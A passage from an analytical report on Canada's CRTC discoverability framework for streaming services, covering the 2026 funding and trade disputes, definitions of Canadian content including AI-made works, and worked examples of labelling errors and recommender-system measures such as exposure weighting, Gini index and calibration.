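|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | The CRTC defines discoverability and says what it expects | Done in May |
| Commitments | Each company measures its starting point and offers commitments, which the CRTC writes into conditions of service | No dates set by late August, and no sign of any since |
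| Reporting | Each company reports what it did and how well it worked; the CRTC can adjust the conditions | Not begun |
| Review | The CRTC reviews the whole sector and may set industry-wide requirements | Not begun |

In the second stage, the CRTC expects companies to commit to measuring their discoverability activities, but only to "work towards" measurable targets based on outcomes. A company's first conditions might therefore contain a baseline and a list of activities but no target.

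The cycle is also slow. The CRTC expects to hold its first review after three years of measurement and reporting, and to consider industry-wide rules at that stage. If the first conditions took effect in mid-2027, which would be fairly quick, the review would begin in mid-2030, seven years after the Online Streaming Act came into force.

The CRTC calls it premature to set a target for all services now, partly because there is still no method of measurement. It adds that services define a Canadian work differently, so a playlist labelled "Canadian" may include songs that would not qualify under its regulations. An industry-wide target of 10% would then be measured against a different definition at each company. This is a good argument against choosing a number in May 2026, but a weaker one for waiting until about 2030, since a planned working group on metadata and metrics could remove much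 of the difficulty sooner.

### What companies and producers asked for

Participants in the consultation generally agreed that having Canadian works in the catalogue is not enough, but they disagreed about how far the CRTC should compel services to do more. Foreign services opposed prescriptive rules, but if there had to be requirements, they wanted the CRTC to tailor them to each platform instead of passing general regulations.

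Canadian companies were divided. Rogers and Cogeco, two cable companies, opposed prescriptive rules and preferred to leave discoverability largely to the market. Bell wanted principles instead of detailed rules. The CBC, the national public broadcaster, supported obligations as long as companies had flexibility in meeting them. The broadcaster TLN Media Group and the Shaw-Rocket Fund were among those that supported enforceable requirements. The Directors Guild of Canada proposed that platforms report on their discoverability strategies, including how works surface through recommendations.

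The split makes more sense in terms of who decides where programmes appear. The Independent Broadcast Group, which represents smaller broadcasters, complained that cable and satellite distributors favour their own channels over independent ones. Rogers, Bell and Quebecor replied that prominence rules would limit their freedom to design packages that customers want. A large Canadian distributor has much the same interest here as Netflix, because both control the placement of other people's programmes.

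The parties also disagreed about who should pay for promotion. The Independent Broadcast Group and the Documentary Organization of Canada wanted a mechanism to fund it. The CBC and the Directors Guild did not want money meant for making programmes to be spent on discoverability.

The CRTC's design is close to the Independent Broadcast Group's proposal for a set of principles with specific obligations for each platform. It also gives foreign services the tailored obligations they had requested as a fallback. Both could accept the design partly because it postpones the most contentious question, which is how much each company must do.

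DIMA's *Let Canadians Choose* (2026), a statement from the music services' trade association the day after the decision, still argued that listeners should decide what they discover. It also objected that the CRTC had published a framework before finishing its separate consultation on audio. The complaint about timing is fair, but the services have lost little so far, because the framework does not yet bind them and the CRTC left room for further decisions on audio.

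### Companies helping to set their own standard

There is a good case for tailoring the requirements to each service. A public broadcaster's app might already give 90% of its impressions to Canadian works, while a service that carries only British drama might give them almost none. A uniform minimum of 10% would change nothing for the broadcaster and could persuade the British drama service to leave Canada. The time a user spends on an unfamiliar work also varies, from three minutes for a song to two hours for a film.

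The weakness is that the company proposes the commitments, and it knows far more about its own screens than the CRTC does. Suppose a film service shows 100 million impressions a month, and 6 million of them go to Canadian works, including 1 million in the top two rows. The company offers to increase Canadian impressions by 20%. It then replaces a row far down the page with a Canadian one:

- All Canadian impressions: 6 million + 1.2 million = 7.2 million, an increase of 20%
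- Canadian impressions in the top two rows: 1 million, as before

The company has kept its promise, though few viewers will notice. The CRTC could object under the guidance against silos, but only if the company's report broke the figures down by row.

The cycle also encourages companies to set easy targets. The CRTC has said that it may not need further measures where companies fully meet their targets, so a company with an easy target is more likely to avoid them. Companies also have some reason to delay improvements until they have measured their baseline, because a low starting point makes later progress look better.

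The CRTC writes the final order itself, and it must publish a draft first, so producers and rival companies can argue that a commitment is too weak. The strongest protection in the design comes in the reporting stage, when the CRTC can change a company's conditions if the promised activities do not improve discoverability, even if the company carried out every one of them.

However, the regulator needs staff to use these powers. Setting separate conditions for 50 companies could take 50 rounds of argument instead of the one needed for a general rule. Legree (2026), in *CRTC sheds jobs despite unfinished work on Online Streaming Act*, reported in September that the regulator was losing employees who worked on implementing the act. The temporary federal funding for that work expires in 2026–27.

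Tailoring would be safer if the CRTC varied only the required level, m, and made every company use the same metric, M. The British drama service might then have a target of 1% and a general service a target of 10%, both measured the same way. The policy asks for standardized metrics only "where possible". Commissioner Bram Abramson dissented largely because the decision delayed work on shared metrics, without which companies' results may not be comparable.

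### The funding dispute

On the same day, the CRTC published a separate funding policy that required large streaming services to contribute 15% of their Canadian revenues to Canadian content, up from 5%. This policy quickly became more politically contentious than the discoverability framework, and the two are easily confused.

The government intervened within two weeks. On 3 June, *Ottawa tells CRTC to change course on increasing streamers' financial contributions* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that Ottawa was directing the CRTC to back down and would give the sector C$600 million instead. The Motion Picture Association, which represents American streaming services, had asked cabinet to reconsider, and the US ambassador had called on Canada to rescind the policy. Prime Minister Mark Carney said the government was looking at what the policy would cost Canadians. The government promised the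 CRTC a new policy direction. By late July, the government planned to remove the payments, according to *Ottawa to ‘eliminate’ streamers’ CanCon payments, provide government funding instead* (Karadeglija, 2026).

None of this repealed the discoverability framework, which rests on a different power in the Broadcasting Act. The framework is also harder for a government to trade away than a levy. If Ottawa drops a levy, it can pay producers from the budget, although Policy Options' *Weighing Ottawa's $600-million alternative to the Netflix tax* (2026) warns that the funding would then depend on later government decisions. Public money is a poor substitute for a discoverability rule unless the government also pays streaming services to feature the films on their home pages.

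The documents overlap on one point, a fund that the discoverability policy also creates for services of exceptional importance, such as channels for Indigenous audiences or linguistic minorities. Large broadcasting groups would pay 1.55% of their audio-visual revenues into the fund, and that payment would count towards their wider spending obligations. A change to those obligations could therefore affect the fund without affecting what services must recommend.

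### Discoverability in the trade talks

Trade talks between Canada and the United States collapsed on Friday 21 August 2026. American tariffs of 50% on C$28 billion of Canadian goods took effect the next morning (Baxter, 2026, *Carney énumère les raisons pour lesquelles le Canada a mis fin*). Carney said the United States had tried at the last minute to keep some car tariffs, limit Canada's right to sign trade deals with other countries and restrict protections for language (Parks, 2026, *Carney outlines last-minute issues with US-Canada trade negotiations*).

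The language dispute was partly about recommender systems. Carney said the United States had pressed Canada to change its position on discoverability rules, and that the US demands would have weakened Canada's ability to protect its culture, including French. But the following Monday, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said French had not been an issue and pointed to the financial contributions instead, according to a Canadian Press explainer published by CJME, a radio station.

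The timing counts somewhat against Greer's version, since Ottawa had announced weeks earlier that it would drop the contributions. But it had not completed the change, so the contributions could still have been in dispute. The Canadian government would not say whether the United States had asked it to repeal the whole Online Streaming Act, a demand that would fit both accounts. According to Carney, discoverability helped to end the talks, but cars and other trade deals were also obstacles.

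Five days after the collapse, the CRTC confirmed that it would go ahead with implementing the streaming rules. In BNN Bloomberg's *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes* (2026), a spokesperson said the regulator would determine exactly how services must make Canadian content available and visible, but the article quotes no new requirements. The CRTC was still finalizing the dates of the proceedings. Unifor (2026), a union with members in the media, welcomed the news and separately urged the government to bring in the contributions.

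### Waiting for Ottawa

The promised policy direction was still in preparation on 22 October, when Legree (2026) reported in *Liberal MPs promise streamers will still have to fund Cancon* that government MPs were telling the industry that large American services would have to pay. Cabinet appears not to have issued the direction by early December. Before it can, the minister must publish a draft, put it before both houses of Parliament and allow at least 30 days for comments. Even a draft published on 5 December could not become final until January 2027.

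News coverage of the new direction concerns contributions, but the direction could also affect recommendations. The previous one, issued in November 2023, covered discoverability as well as broadcasting finances, and the CRTC must follow such directions. The CRTC could reasonably wait to read the new direction before setting conditions for individual companies.

The November budget also left the funding dispute unresolved. It set aside C$600 million for Canadian news and cultural content, which the culture minister, Marc Miller, said was for use on "a relatively emergency basis". Van Dyk (2026), in *Culture minister insists Canada will eventually force streaming giants to pay*, reported on 9 November that Miller still expected streaming services to contribute but would not say when. Four days later, Carney's office declined to say whether such payments were still possible, according to CP24's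 *Federal government won’t clarify stance on possibility of future streamer payments* (2026).

The CRTC is handling music separately. In February 2025 it opened consultation 2025-52 on what should count as Canadian audio content and whether the existing tools for supporting it and making it discoverable still work. It appears not to have issued a decision by early December 2026. As its latest practical step, the CRTC (2026) launched a free, downloadable database of Canadian music on 29 October. The database imposes no obligations on streaming services, but they could use it to prepare for the second stage of the cycle, since they can't measure how often they recommend Canadian songs until they know which songs are Canadian.

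## Deciding which works count

A recommender system can favour local works only if they are labelled as local in the service's database. The compliance report depends on the same labels. If nobody has labelled a Québec thriller as local, the software will skip it when filling a place reserved for local thrillers, and its plays will not count towards the company's target.

Deciding which works count requires writing a definition and finding out which works meet it. These tasks conflict because a definition that closely fits the cultural goal tends to depend on facts that nobody has collected.

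### Songs and the nationality of their makers

Canadian radio stations must play a set share of Canadian songs, and the regulator decides which songs qualify with a test called MAPL. According to the CRTC's *The MAPL system*, a song must generally meet at least two of four conditions:

- Music: a Canadian composed all of the music.
- Artist: a Canadian is the principal performer of the music or the lyrics.
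- Performance: the song is a live performance recorded wholly in Canada, or performed wholly in Canada and broadcast live there.
- Lyrics: a Canadian wrote all of the lyrics.

"Canadian" covers citizens, permanent residents and people who ordinarily lived in Canada for the six months before they contributed. The label applies to the song rather than the singer. An American star's recording qualifies if a Canadian wrote the words and music, but songs by Americans that a Canadian star records in Los Angeles don't qualify.

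In 1991 the Canadian rock singer Bryan Adams released one of the year's biggest albums, *Waking Up the Neighbours*, but under the test its songs did not count as Canadian. Adams had written them with a foreign producer, Robert John "Mutt" Lange, and had recorded them partly outside Canada. The test gave no credit for a half share of the songwriting, so the songs met only the artist condition.

The rules now contain an exception for songs performed live or recorded after 1 September 1991. If a Canadian worked with a non-Canadian and receives at least half the credit for both music and lyrics, the song needs to meet only one other condition, either artist or performance. This is fairer to people like Adams, but a service now has to know how the writers split the credit, which only the performing rights societies record.

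Adams still criticizes the rules. In the CRTC's *Transcription, Audience du 29 septembre 2025* (2025), Spotify quotes him as saying that they "just make it harder for new artists to break through". Participants in the CRTC's *Industry Discussions on Canadian Content Definitions for the Audio Sector* also wanted more flexibility for Canadians who work internationally.

The CRTC has suggested replacing MAPL with MAL, which stands for music, artist and lyrics. In December 2025, SOCAN Magazine reported that SOCAN, the society that collects royalties for Canadian songwriters, supported the change. Dropping the performance condition would also help streaming services, since they would no longer need to know where a song was recorded. But when the CRTC launched its song database in October 2026, it still referred people to MAPL.

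### Films, points and copyright

For films and television, the CRTC (2025) adopted a new definition of a "Canadian program" in November 2025. It combines the nationality of the makers with ownership and spending. A production earns points for each key creative job that a Canadian holds, and its score is a percentage of the points available for the jobs it actually uses. The pass mark depends on who owns the copyright:

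| Canadian share of copyright | Minimum score | Jobs Canadians must hold (live action) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 60% | Director or screenwriter, and one of the two leads |
| 20% to 50% | 80% | Director and screenwriter, and one of the two leads |
| Less than 20% | Cannot qualify | – |

At least 75% of the production's service costs must also be paid to Canadians, and at least 75% of post-production costs must be for work done in Canada by Canadians or Canadian companies.

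A hypothetical thriller has nine points available: two each for the director and the screenwriter, and one each for two leads, the director of photography, the composer and the editor. Everyone in these roles is Canadian except the screenwriter, so the film scores 7 out of 9, or 77.8%. If Canadians own 60% of the copyright and the film meets the spending rules, it counts as Canadian. If they own 40%, it does not, because it scores below 80% and lacks a Canadian screenwriter.

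The two versions would look identical on screen, so no software could work out the right label by analysing the film, however well it recognized accents and skylines. To label the film correctly, the service needs the certificate or the contracts behind it.

The definition also depends little on what a film depicts. A film set in Boston can qualify if a Canadian team makes it, but an American team's film about Montréal probably cannot. Some groups told the CRTC that cultural tests were too subjective, but IATSE, a union of film and theatre crews, replied that other countries used objective ones. The CRTC compromised with an optional bonus point for Canadian characters and settings. To earn it, a drama must have only Canadian lead characters (up to five), identify them as Canadian in its synopsis, and take place entirely in Canada.

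The CRTC said that the new criteria would apply only once new regulations were in force. Until then it would keep using the old system, which generally requires six points out of ten. A catalogue will therefore contain works certified under different rules, and a service that reports a single figure for its share of Canadian works will be counting them together.

### Works originally in French

Québec's act is concerned with language. It favours "original French-language" works but leaves the government to define them by regulation, a power that Cassels, a Canadian law firm, compares to the CRTC's system for Canadian content. If the government used language alone, the results would often differ from MAPL's:

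| Song | Canadian under MAPL | Originally in French |
|---|---|---|
| A Montréal singer writes and performs it in English | Yes | No |
| A Paris singer writes, records and performs it in French | No | Yes |
| A Montréal singer records it in Paris, in French, with words and music by French writers | No | Yes |
| A Canadian writes the words and music in French, and a Belgian star sings it | Yes | Yes |

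Spotify told the CRTC that Canadian artists account for 55% of the francophone music streamed in Québec, so the other 45% comes from elsewhere. Under a pure language rule, a service could meet its obligation with hits from France. That would be reasonable if the aim is for young people to hear French, but it wouldn't help Québec's musicians. The government could add a test of origin, but services would then need the same nationality data that MAPL requires.

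Language is much easier to identify than nationality. Software can usually recognize the language of a soundtrack, although a French soundtrack could be the original or a dub. Instrumental music needs its own rule, such as MAPL's, under which an instrumental performance of a Canadian's composition qualifies.

### Works made with AI

Under the November 2025 policy, humans should fill the key creative positions in a Canadian programme. Producers may use AI as a tool, but the CRTC wants people to keep creative control and will consider whether they do when it certifies productions. Pelmorex, which runs weather channels, had told the CRTC that it wanted its AI-assisted avatar to count as Canadian when its Canadian staff produced it. A technology trade association had argued that nobody could practically determine the nationality of an AI system's output.

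The CRTC avoids that problem by asking about the nationality of the people involved. But it doesn't say how much of a script a model may draft before the human no longer counts as the screenwriter. Its discussion of AI also doesn't explain how to score a film with no human writer. If a model had written the thriller above, the CRTC could treat the screenwriter's job as unfilled and score the film 7 out of 9, or treat the job as unused and score it 7 out of 7.

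The policy covers only audio-visual works. For songs, MAPL requires "a Canadian" to compose the music or write the lyrics, which seems to exclude a track that a model generated by itself. It is less clear whether someone in Toronto who typed the prompt has "composed" anything. The definition of a Canadian also includes holders of radio licences, which are usually companies, so it does not explicitly require a composer to be human.

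The status of AI-generated works is also unsettled elsewhere. The EU directive does not mention AI and generally defines European works by where their producers are established and where most of the authors and workers live, so a largely generated film might qualify if the few people involved lived in Europe. A Québec rule based on language alone would be more open to generated works, because a model can write French lyrics as easily as English ones.

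Australia's recorded music industry has itself decided to bar wholly AI-generated tracks from its official charts, according to the Associated Press' *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (2026). Excluding such tracks from a chart or a quota requires knowing how each track was made. AFP's *Music industry launches AI-generated content labels* (2026) reports that several music organizations unveiled a labelling system. The labels could supply this information if record companies adopt them widely and fill them in honestly.

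### What Spotify knows about its artists

Xenia Manning, Spotify's director of global music policy, told the CRTC on 29 September 2025 that record labels do not supply artists' nationality in a machine-readable form. Artists can state their own nationality, hometown and language on Spotify's dashboard for musicians. Spotify's editors fill the gaps by hand, reading artists' social media and researching their background. Elizabeth Phipps, from Spotify's music team, said at the same hearing that this manual work could not be scaled up to the whole platform.

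Even perfect information about performers would not be enough to apply MAPL. It helps with the artist condition but not with the conditions on the composer, the lyricist or the place of recording.

The music industry already has standard identifiers for compositions, performers and others involved in a recording. According to Manning, recordings reach Spotify with a code for the recording, but the vast majority lack the other identifiers. Manning warned the CRTC not to assume that a new standard for nationality would solve the problem, since record companies might not use that one either. SOCAN had said in the same proceeding that rightsholders do not collect the nationality of the songwriters they represent.

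The CRTC's chairperson was not entirely convinced, and asked whether Spotify didn't already know which artists were Canadian if it could say how much it paid them in royalties. Manning replied that Spotify pays rightsholders, not artists, and that its nationality data was approximate. The chairperson then asked why something as precise as nationality would vary from one service to another. Manning answered that each service collects its own information and cannot see how the others do it.

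Spotify's answer is plausible, but the company relied on its approximate data when that helped its case. The 55% figure came from the same testimony, as did the claim that people in Canada spend 1.3 million hours a day listening to Canadian artists on Spotify. If the data is good enough to show the regulator that discoverability is working, it should be good enough for a provisional baseline, with the method and likely error stated. Manning's stronger objection is that a strict definition could exclude artists from promotion just because their paperwork is incomplete. This would most hurt new artists without a large label, who are among the people the policy is supposed to help.

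Manning, asked what would make the work easier for Spotify, wanted content producers to deliver all the relevant facts in machine-readable form. The new database is a partial substitute because it combines information from several industry sources. Blake (2026), in *CRTC Builds a Free Song List for Canadian Radio. Is It Needed?*, points out that it is aimed at radio stations. It also begins with popular songs. Many French and Indigenous songs have yet to be added, so the songs that most need a recommender's help may be the last to get reliable labels.

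### Whether to set standards now

Video has better records, because public bodies certify Canadian films and programmes one by one. Films also have international identifiers, but Apple, TELUS and the Canadian Media Producers Association told the CRTC that no trusted source links those identifiers to a work's certification. Several companies said they do not receive accurate data on certified programmes, so they decide for themselves what to promote as Canadian.

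The CRTC's planned working group is meant to close this gap for video by agreeing on definitions, calculations, trusted sources and ways of verifying data. Membership is voluntary and open to anyone interested. Amazon offered to take part, but Amazon, Apple and Google all warned that metadata obligations could be burdensome. The CRTC left the group's first tasks for a later announcement.

Commissioner Abramson's dissent accepted the framework's general direction but proposed a faster start on shared data. Abramson would have included a request for information in the policy itself, with public answers due within 45 days, by 5 July 2026. The request would have asked companies which data fields they would use to report on Canadian works, and what they record about language and Indigenous origin. It would also have asked which identifiers the CRTC should add to its list of certified programmes,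 and in what file format.

A working group would then have had about three years to deliver six reports, three on video and three on audio. The video report on identifying Canadian works was due within 12 months, the one on consumption data 12 months later, and the one on availability and discoverability 12 months after that. The audio reports would have started nine months after the CRTC settled its definition of a Canadian song. It had apparently not done so by early December 2026, and even if it had decided that month, the last audio report could have come as late as September 2029.

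Abramson acknowledged that the majority had a legitimate concern about acting too early, since early standards can lock in bad assumptions, and that large companies can dominate the groups that write standards. But the request for information would not have required anyone to comply with a standard, and the group could have revised its work as it went.

The majority's caution makes more sense for some data than for others. There is a case for waiting to set a standard for prominence, because it could go out of date when a service redesigns its home page. A film's Canadian certification does not depend on the home page, so the CRTC could add international identifiers to its list of certified programmes now, which would help with every later measurement.

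### How labelling errors mislead

Suppose that 10% of the plays on a service really go to local works. Its labels catch 80% of those plays, but also wrongly mark 5% of all other plays as local. Out of 1,000 plays:

- Local plays marked local: 80% of 100 = 80
- Other plays marked local: 5% of 900 = 45
- Measured local share: 125 / 1,000 = 12.5%
- Marked plays that are not local: 45 / 125 = 36%

The measured share is only 2.5 points too high because the missed plays partly offset the wrongly marked ones, but the labels are much less accurate than that small error suggests. If the service gave every marked work extra impressions in proportion to its plays, 36% of the extra impressions would go to works that are not local, and the works that account for a fifth of truly local listening would get none.

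The errors become more serious when a regulator compares services. Call this one Service A, and suppose that Service B has a higher local share and more careful labels:

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| True local share of plays | 10% | 12% |
| Local plays that the labels catch | 80% | 90% |
| Other plays wrongly marked local | 5% | 1% |
| Measured local share | 12.5% | 11.7% |

With a target of 12%, the regulator would pass Service A and fail Service B, although B's users play more local works. B's measured share would have been higher if it had labelled its catalogue less carefully. Service A could also report progress without any change in listening. If it began to mislabel 7% of other plays as local, its measured share would rise to 14.3%.

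A regulator can correct for this if it knows the error rates. Where s is the share of local plays that the labels catch and f is the share of other plays they wrongly mark,

true share = (measured share − f) / (s − f)

For Service A, this gives (12.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 10%. To estimate s and f, someone has to take a random sample of plays and check by hand which works are local. The sample must include unmarked plays, because checking only marked plays would not find the local works that were left unmarked.

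Small communities have the most to lose from bad labels. If music in an Indigenous language makes up 0.5% of plays and the labels are as poor as Service A's, the measured share will be about 5.4%, nearly eleven times the true share. About 93% of the plays counted will be of other music.

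## Choosing what to measure

Even with perfect labels, the question of how much local content a service offers has several correct answers, and they can differ widely. An invented music service shows this. Its catalogue has 1,000 songs, 200 of them local, and it has two users, Anna and Ben. Each time one of them opens the app, it shows a list of ten songs, three of them local. Together they open it 100 times in a month, which makes 1,000 impressions, and they play 30 songs from the lists.

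| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue share | Local titles / all titles | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Impression share | Local impressions / all impressions | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
| Exposure share | Position weights of local impressions / position weights of all impressions | 20% to 47%, depending on the slots |
| Click-through rate | Clicks on local works / local impressions | 6 / 300 = 2% (other songs: 24 / 700 = 3.4%) |
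| Consumption share | Local plays or minutes / all plays or minutes | 6 / 30 = 20% of plays; 8 / 80 = 10% of minutes |
| Absolute volume | Local plays or minutes | 6 plays, 8 minutes |

If a law required "25% local content", this service would comply on some of these measures and break the law on others.

### What the basic measures miss

Catalogue share does not depend on what the service shows anyone. Impression share does, but it treats every slot alike. Exposure share gives each slot a weight, commonly 1/log2(1 + position). The top slot then has a weight of 1, the third 0.5 and the tenth 0.29, and all ten add up to 4.54. The three local songs hold 30% of the slots wherever they are, but their share of the exposure depends on their position:

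- Slots 8 to 10: (0.32 + 0.30 + 0.29) / 4.54 ≈ 20%
- Slots 1 to 3: (1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50) / 4.54 ≈ 47%

These weights are a convention from the evaluation of search engines. With steeper weights of 1/position, the same two lists would score 11% and 63%. Viewers' attention may follow neither formula. In the eye-tracking study of Netflix-like screens, participants looked at the first film in the sixth row 63% as often as at the first film in the top row, whereas the logarithmic formula gives sixth place only 36% of the top weight. A regulator should therefore fix the weights for each type of screen, ideally from evidence of where people look, so that each company can't pick the formula that gives it the best score.

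Click-through rate measures how often users play the local songs they are shown, but a company can raise it by showing fewer of them. Suppose the service works out when Anna and Ben are most likely to accept a local song, and shows them only 50 local songs instead of 300. The rate rises from 2% to 8%, but local plays fall from six to four. A rule that brings local songs to a wider audience will usually lower the rate, because it also reaches people who are less likely to play them, so a lower rate is not evidence that the rule has failed.

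Consumption share depends on whether we count plays or minutes. Anna and Ben skipped most of the local songs early, so these songs have 20% of the plays but only 10% of the minutes. Minutes are the safer unit when the software starts songs automatically, because a company could otherwise raise its share with plays that nobody wanted. A low share in either unit could mean that people dislike local music or that the service seldom recommends it.

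### Where the CRTC's examples fit

The CRTC's policy of May 2026 gives examples of what services could measure:

| The CRTC's example | Type of measure |
|---|---|
| Recording which works are in the catalogue throughout the year, including those in French and Indigenous languages | Catalogue count |
| Counting impressions and their click-through rate | Impression count and click-through rate |
| Counting downloads and uses of other services through a platform | Absolute volume, for apps instead of works |
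| Measuring viewing and listening, and setting targets for them | Absolute volume |
| Telling partners which paths led users to their works | Plays broken down by source |

Recording the catalogue all year is sensible because a service could otherwise add cheap titles just before an annual count. But none of the examples includes position, even though the policy requires services to measure prominence. The examples also count only Canadian and Indigenous works, and nobody can calculate those works' share without totals for everything else. The regulator should ask for both the totals and the positions.

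### Share against volume

Participants at the CRTC's September 2025 hearing on music disagreed about whether to use a share as a measure at all. Jérôme Payette spoke for APEM, which represents music publishers in Québec and francophone publishers elsewhere in Canada. He put the market share of Canadian music at 10% and that of French-language music at less than 2%, and called this a problem for culture and income. ADISQ, a Québec music industry association, said that performers from Québec received only 7% of on-demand streams in the province in 2024. APEM wanted the CRTC to judge any discoverability rule by whether market share rose, and to change its approach if the share did not rise.

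Spotify preferred absolute numbers to percentages. Manning, its policy director, warned that a single-digit percentage can look like a problem when it isn't one, and said that 10% of the music on Spotify earns more in royalties than 10% on any other service. When a commissioner asked what percentage of all music streamed in Québec was francophone, Manning said Spotify could look into it. Yet Spotify had opened with a percentage, saying that 55% of francophone streams in Québec go to Canadian artists.

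DIMA (2025), the streaming services' association, made the argument more fully in its final submission. Listening is not a "zero sum game", it wrote, because satisfied users listen more. Canadian music can therefore gain plays while its share falls. The arithmetic is correct. Suppose that a year later Anna and Ben play twice as many songs:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All plays in a month | 30 | 60 |
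| Local plays | 6 | 9 |
| Local share | 20% | 15% |

Local plays are up by half, and the local share is down by a quarter.

Local musicians aren't necessarily better off as a result. Streaming services generally divide a pool of revenue among rightsholders according to their share of plays, so local income is the pool multiplied by the local share. Anna and Ben pay the same subscription however much they listen. If the pool stays at $30, local income falls from $6 to $4.50. The pool would have to grow by a third, to $40, to keep local income at $6. DIMA points out that the industry's revenues have grown strongly, and the pool could grow by that much if enough new subscribers join. But then the royalties would be the evidence that musicians are doing well, and the number of plays would add little.

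DIMA would measure success by royalties, exports and the number of Canadians who pay for music. It reports that Canadian artists get about ten streams abroad for every one in Canada. That matters a good deal if the aim is to support musicians, but a hit in Brazil doesn't help a teenager in Montréal discover songs in French. DIMA is also selective about royalties. In its submission, it rejects figures from SOCAN, the songwriters' royalty society, when critics use them to argue that Canadian music is struggling, partly because they measure money distributed instead of money collected. But in a footnote, it cites SOCAN's record-high distributions in 2024 as evidence of growth.

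The amount of local music played on one service can also rise while people hear less of it overall. Commercial radio in Canada must generally play 35% Canadian songs. Someone who moves ten hours of listening a week from radio to a service where 10% of the music is Canadian adds an hour of Canadian music to that service's total, but hears two and a half fewer hours of it overall. A government worried about how much French or Canadian music people hear needs data on hours per person across all media, which no single service can supply.

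A share has its own weakness, because it doesn't show how much listeners' preferences or the services' recommendations contributed to it. Radio consultants told the same hearing that Canadian artists received 3.6 billion of the 43 billion streams in Canada in the first eight months of 2025, or about 8%. They treated this as a measure of what listeners naturally choose and argued for lower radio quotas. APEM used a similar figure to argue that streaming services should be made to recommend more Canadian music.

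APEM measures the share of a repertoire's plays that come from the service's recommendations. This share was 20% on Spotify for its sample of mostly francophone Canadian artists. The number is easy to misread. Commissioner Abramson asked why it was so much higher than the 10% market share, and Payette explained that the two percentages measure different things. Manning objected to calling plays from personalized playlists "passive", but confirmed that Spotify knows which plays come from playlists, from algorithms and from users' own selections.

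The indicator can also improve because an artist is losing popularity. An artist with 200 plays from recommendations and 800 from other sources gets 20% of plays from recommendations. If fans lose interest and the 800 drops to 467, that share rises to 30%, even though recommendations still produce only 200 plays. APEM's plan to use market share as the final test would detect this.

Payette's second indicator was impressions, and APEM asked for 50% more promotion of French-language music than of other music in the francophone market. Payette gave the example of 75 impressions for French-language music when other music gets 50. Taken literally, that gives French songs 60% of all impressions. If the 50% applied instead to impressions per play, a repertoire with 7% of plays would get about 10% of impressions. The regulator would have to decide which it meant before asking for data.

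### Variety within a list

Recommender system researchers have developed other measures, mostly for news. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron, 2025) distinguishes descriptive diversity, which is variety of any kind, from normative diversity, which serves a social goal such as including more voices.

The standard descriptive measure is intra-list distance, the average difference between the items in a list:

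ILD = sum of the distances between all pairs / number of pairs

Anna's list has three local songs and seven others. If the distance between two songs is 1 when only one of them is local and 0 otherwise, 3 × 7 = 21 of the list's 45 pairs have a distance of 1, so the score is 21 / 45 = 0.47. A list with seven local songs and three others gets the same score. A list with no local songs scores 0, and so does a list with only local songs. If distance depends on genre instead, a list can score highly with no local songs.

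The Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, shows how unevenly impressions are spread:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of impressions for song i, n is the number of songs and x̄ is the average. The index G is 0 if every song gets the same number and close to 1 if a few songs get them all. It is most useful within the local catalogue. If the service fills its local slots with the same three hits all month, each gets 100 impressions, the other 197 local songs get none, and G is 0.985. If it rotates 150 songs with two impressions each, G is 0.25. The impression share is 30% either way. A low Gini index is not always better, though, because two impressions are hardly enough to bring a song any listeners.

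### Distance from a reference mix

Calibration measures how closely the recommended mix matches a reference mix, usually the user's past listening. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) sets out the usual version, which relies on Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions:

C(p, q) = Σ p(g) × log(p(g) / q̃(g)), where q̃(g) = (1 − α)q(g) + αp(g)

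For each category g, p is its share of the reference mix and q is its share of the recommendations. The small number α prevents division by zero when a category is missing from the recommendations. It is normally 0.01, according to *Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems* (2025). The score is 0 when the recommendations match the reference mix perfectly.

Suppose local songs made up 10% of Anna's past listening. Using natural logarithms, and ignoring position for now, her possible lists score as follows:

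- No local songs: 0.37
- One local song in ten: 0
- Three local songs in ten: 0.11

The measure protects a minor taste that Anna already has, because it penalizes leaving that taste out more than recommending too much of it. But it also counts any attempt to widen her taste as an error. For someone who has never played a local song, the best-scoring list contains no local songs. A regulator that adopted this version would be asking services to preserve the habits it wants to change.

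The reference mix does not have to be the past. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a proposal to combine each user's mix with one that experts set for the whole system. If the public reference were 30% local and counted equally with Anna's 10%, the target for her would be 20%. Some versions also weight the recommendations by position. With the logarithmic weights, three local songs in slots 8 to 10 would meet that target almost exactly, while the same songs at the top would overshoot it. (Engineers can also build calibration into the ranking itself.)

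RADio, a set of measures designed for news, extends the idea to several reference mixes. It grew out of *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), which tried to connect technical diversity scores with democratic values. The references below follow Heitz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Informfully Recommenders*, except that fragmentation here compares two users' recommendations:

| RADio measure | Reference | Question in the music example |
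|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The user's own history | Does Anna get her usual mix? |
| Representation | The available works | Do the lists match the catalogue's 20% of local songs? |
| Alternative voices | The available works, split into minority and majority voices | Do Indigenous artists appear as often as their place in the catalogue suggests? |
| Activation | The available works, by emotional tone | Are the lists more rousing than the catalogue? |
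| Fragmentation | Another user's recommendations | Do Anna and Ben get the same songs? |

RADio can take account of position, and it typically uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each mix with the average of the two:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m), where m = (p + q) / 2

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence without the α adjustment. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. As *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) points out, neither extreme is good or bad in itself. Compared with a catalogue that is 20% local, a list with 30% local songs and a list with 10% both score about 0.01, so a regulator who saw only the score could not tell whether a list had more local music than the catalogue or less. The catalogue may also be a poor reference. *D-RDW* (2025) aims for a large divergence from its collection of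 news articles because the collection is unbalanced.

Fragmentation comes closest to measuring whether people share a culture, but it does not depend on which items they share. If Anna's and Ben's lists have only the three local songs in common, their fragmentation is 0.7, ignoring position. If they have the seven foreign songs in common but no local ones, it falls to 0.3.

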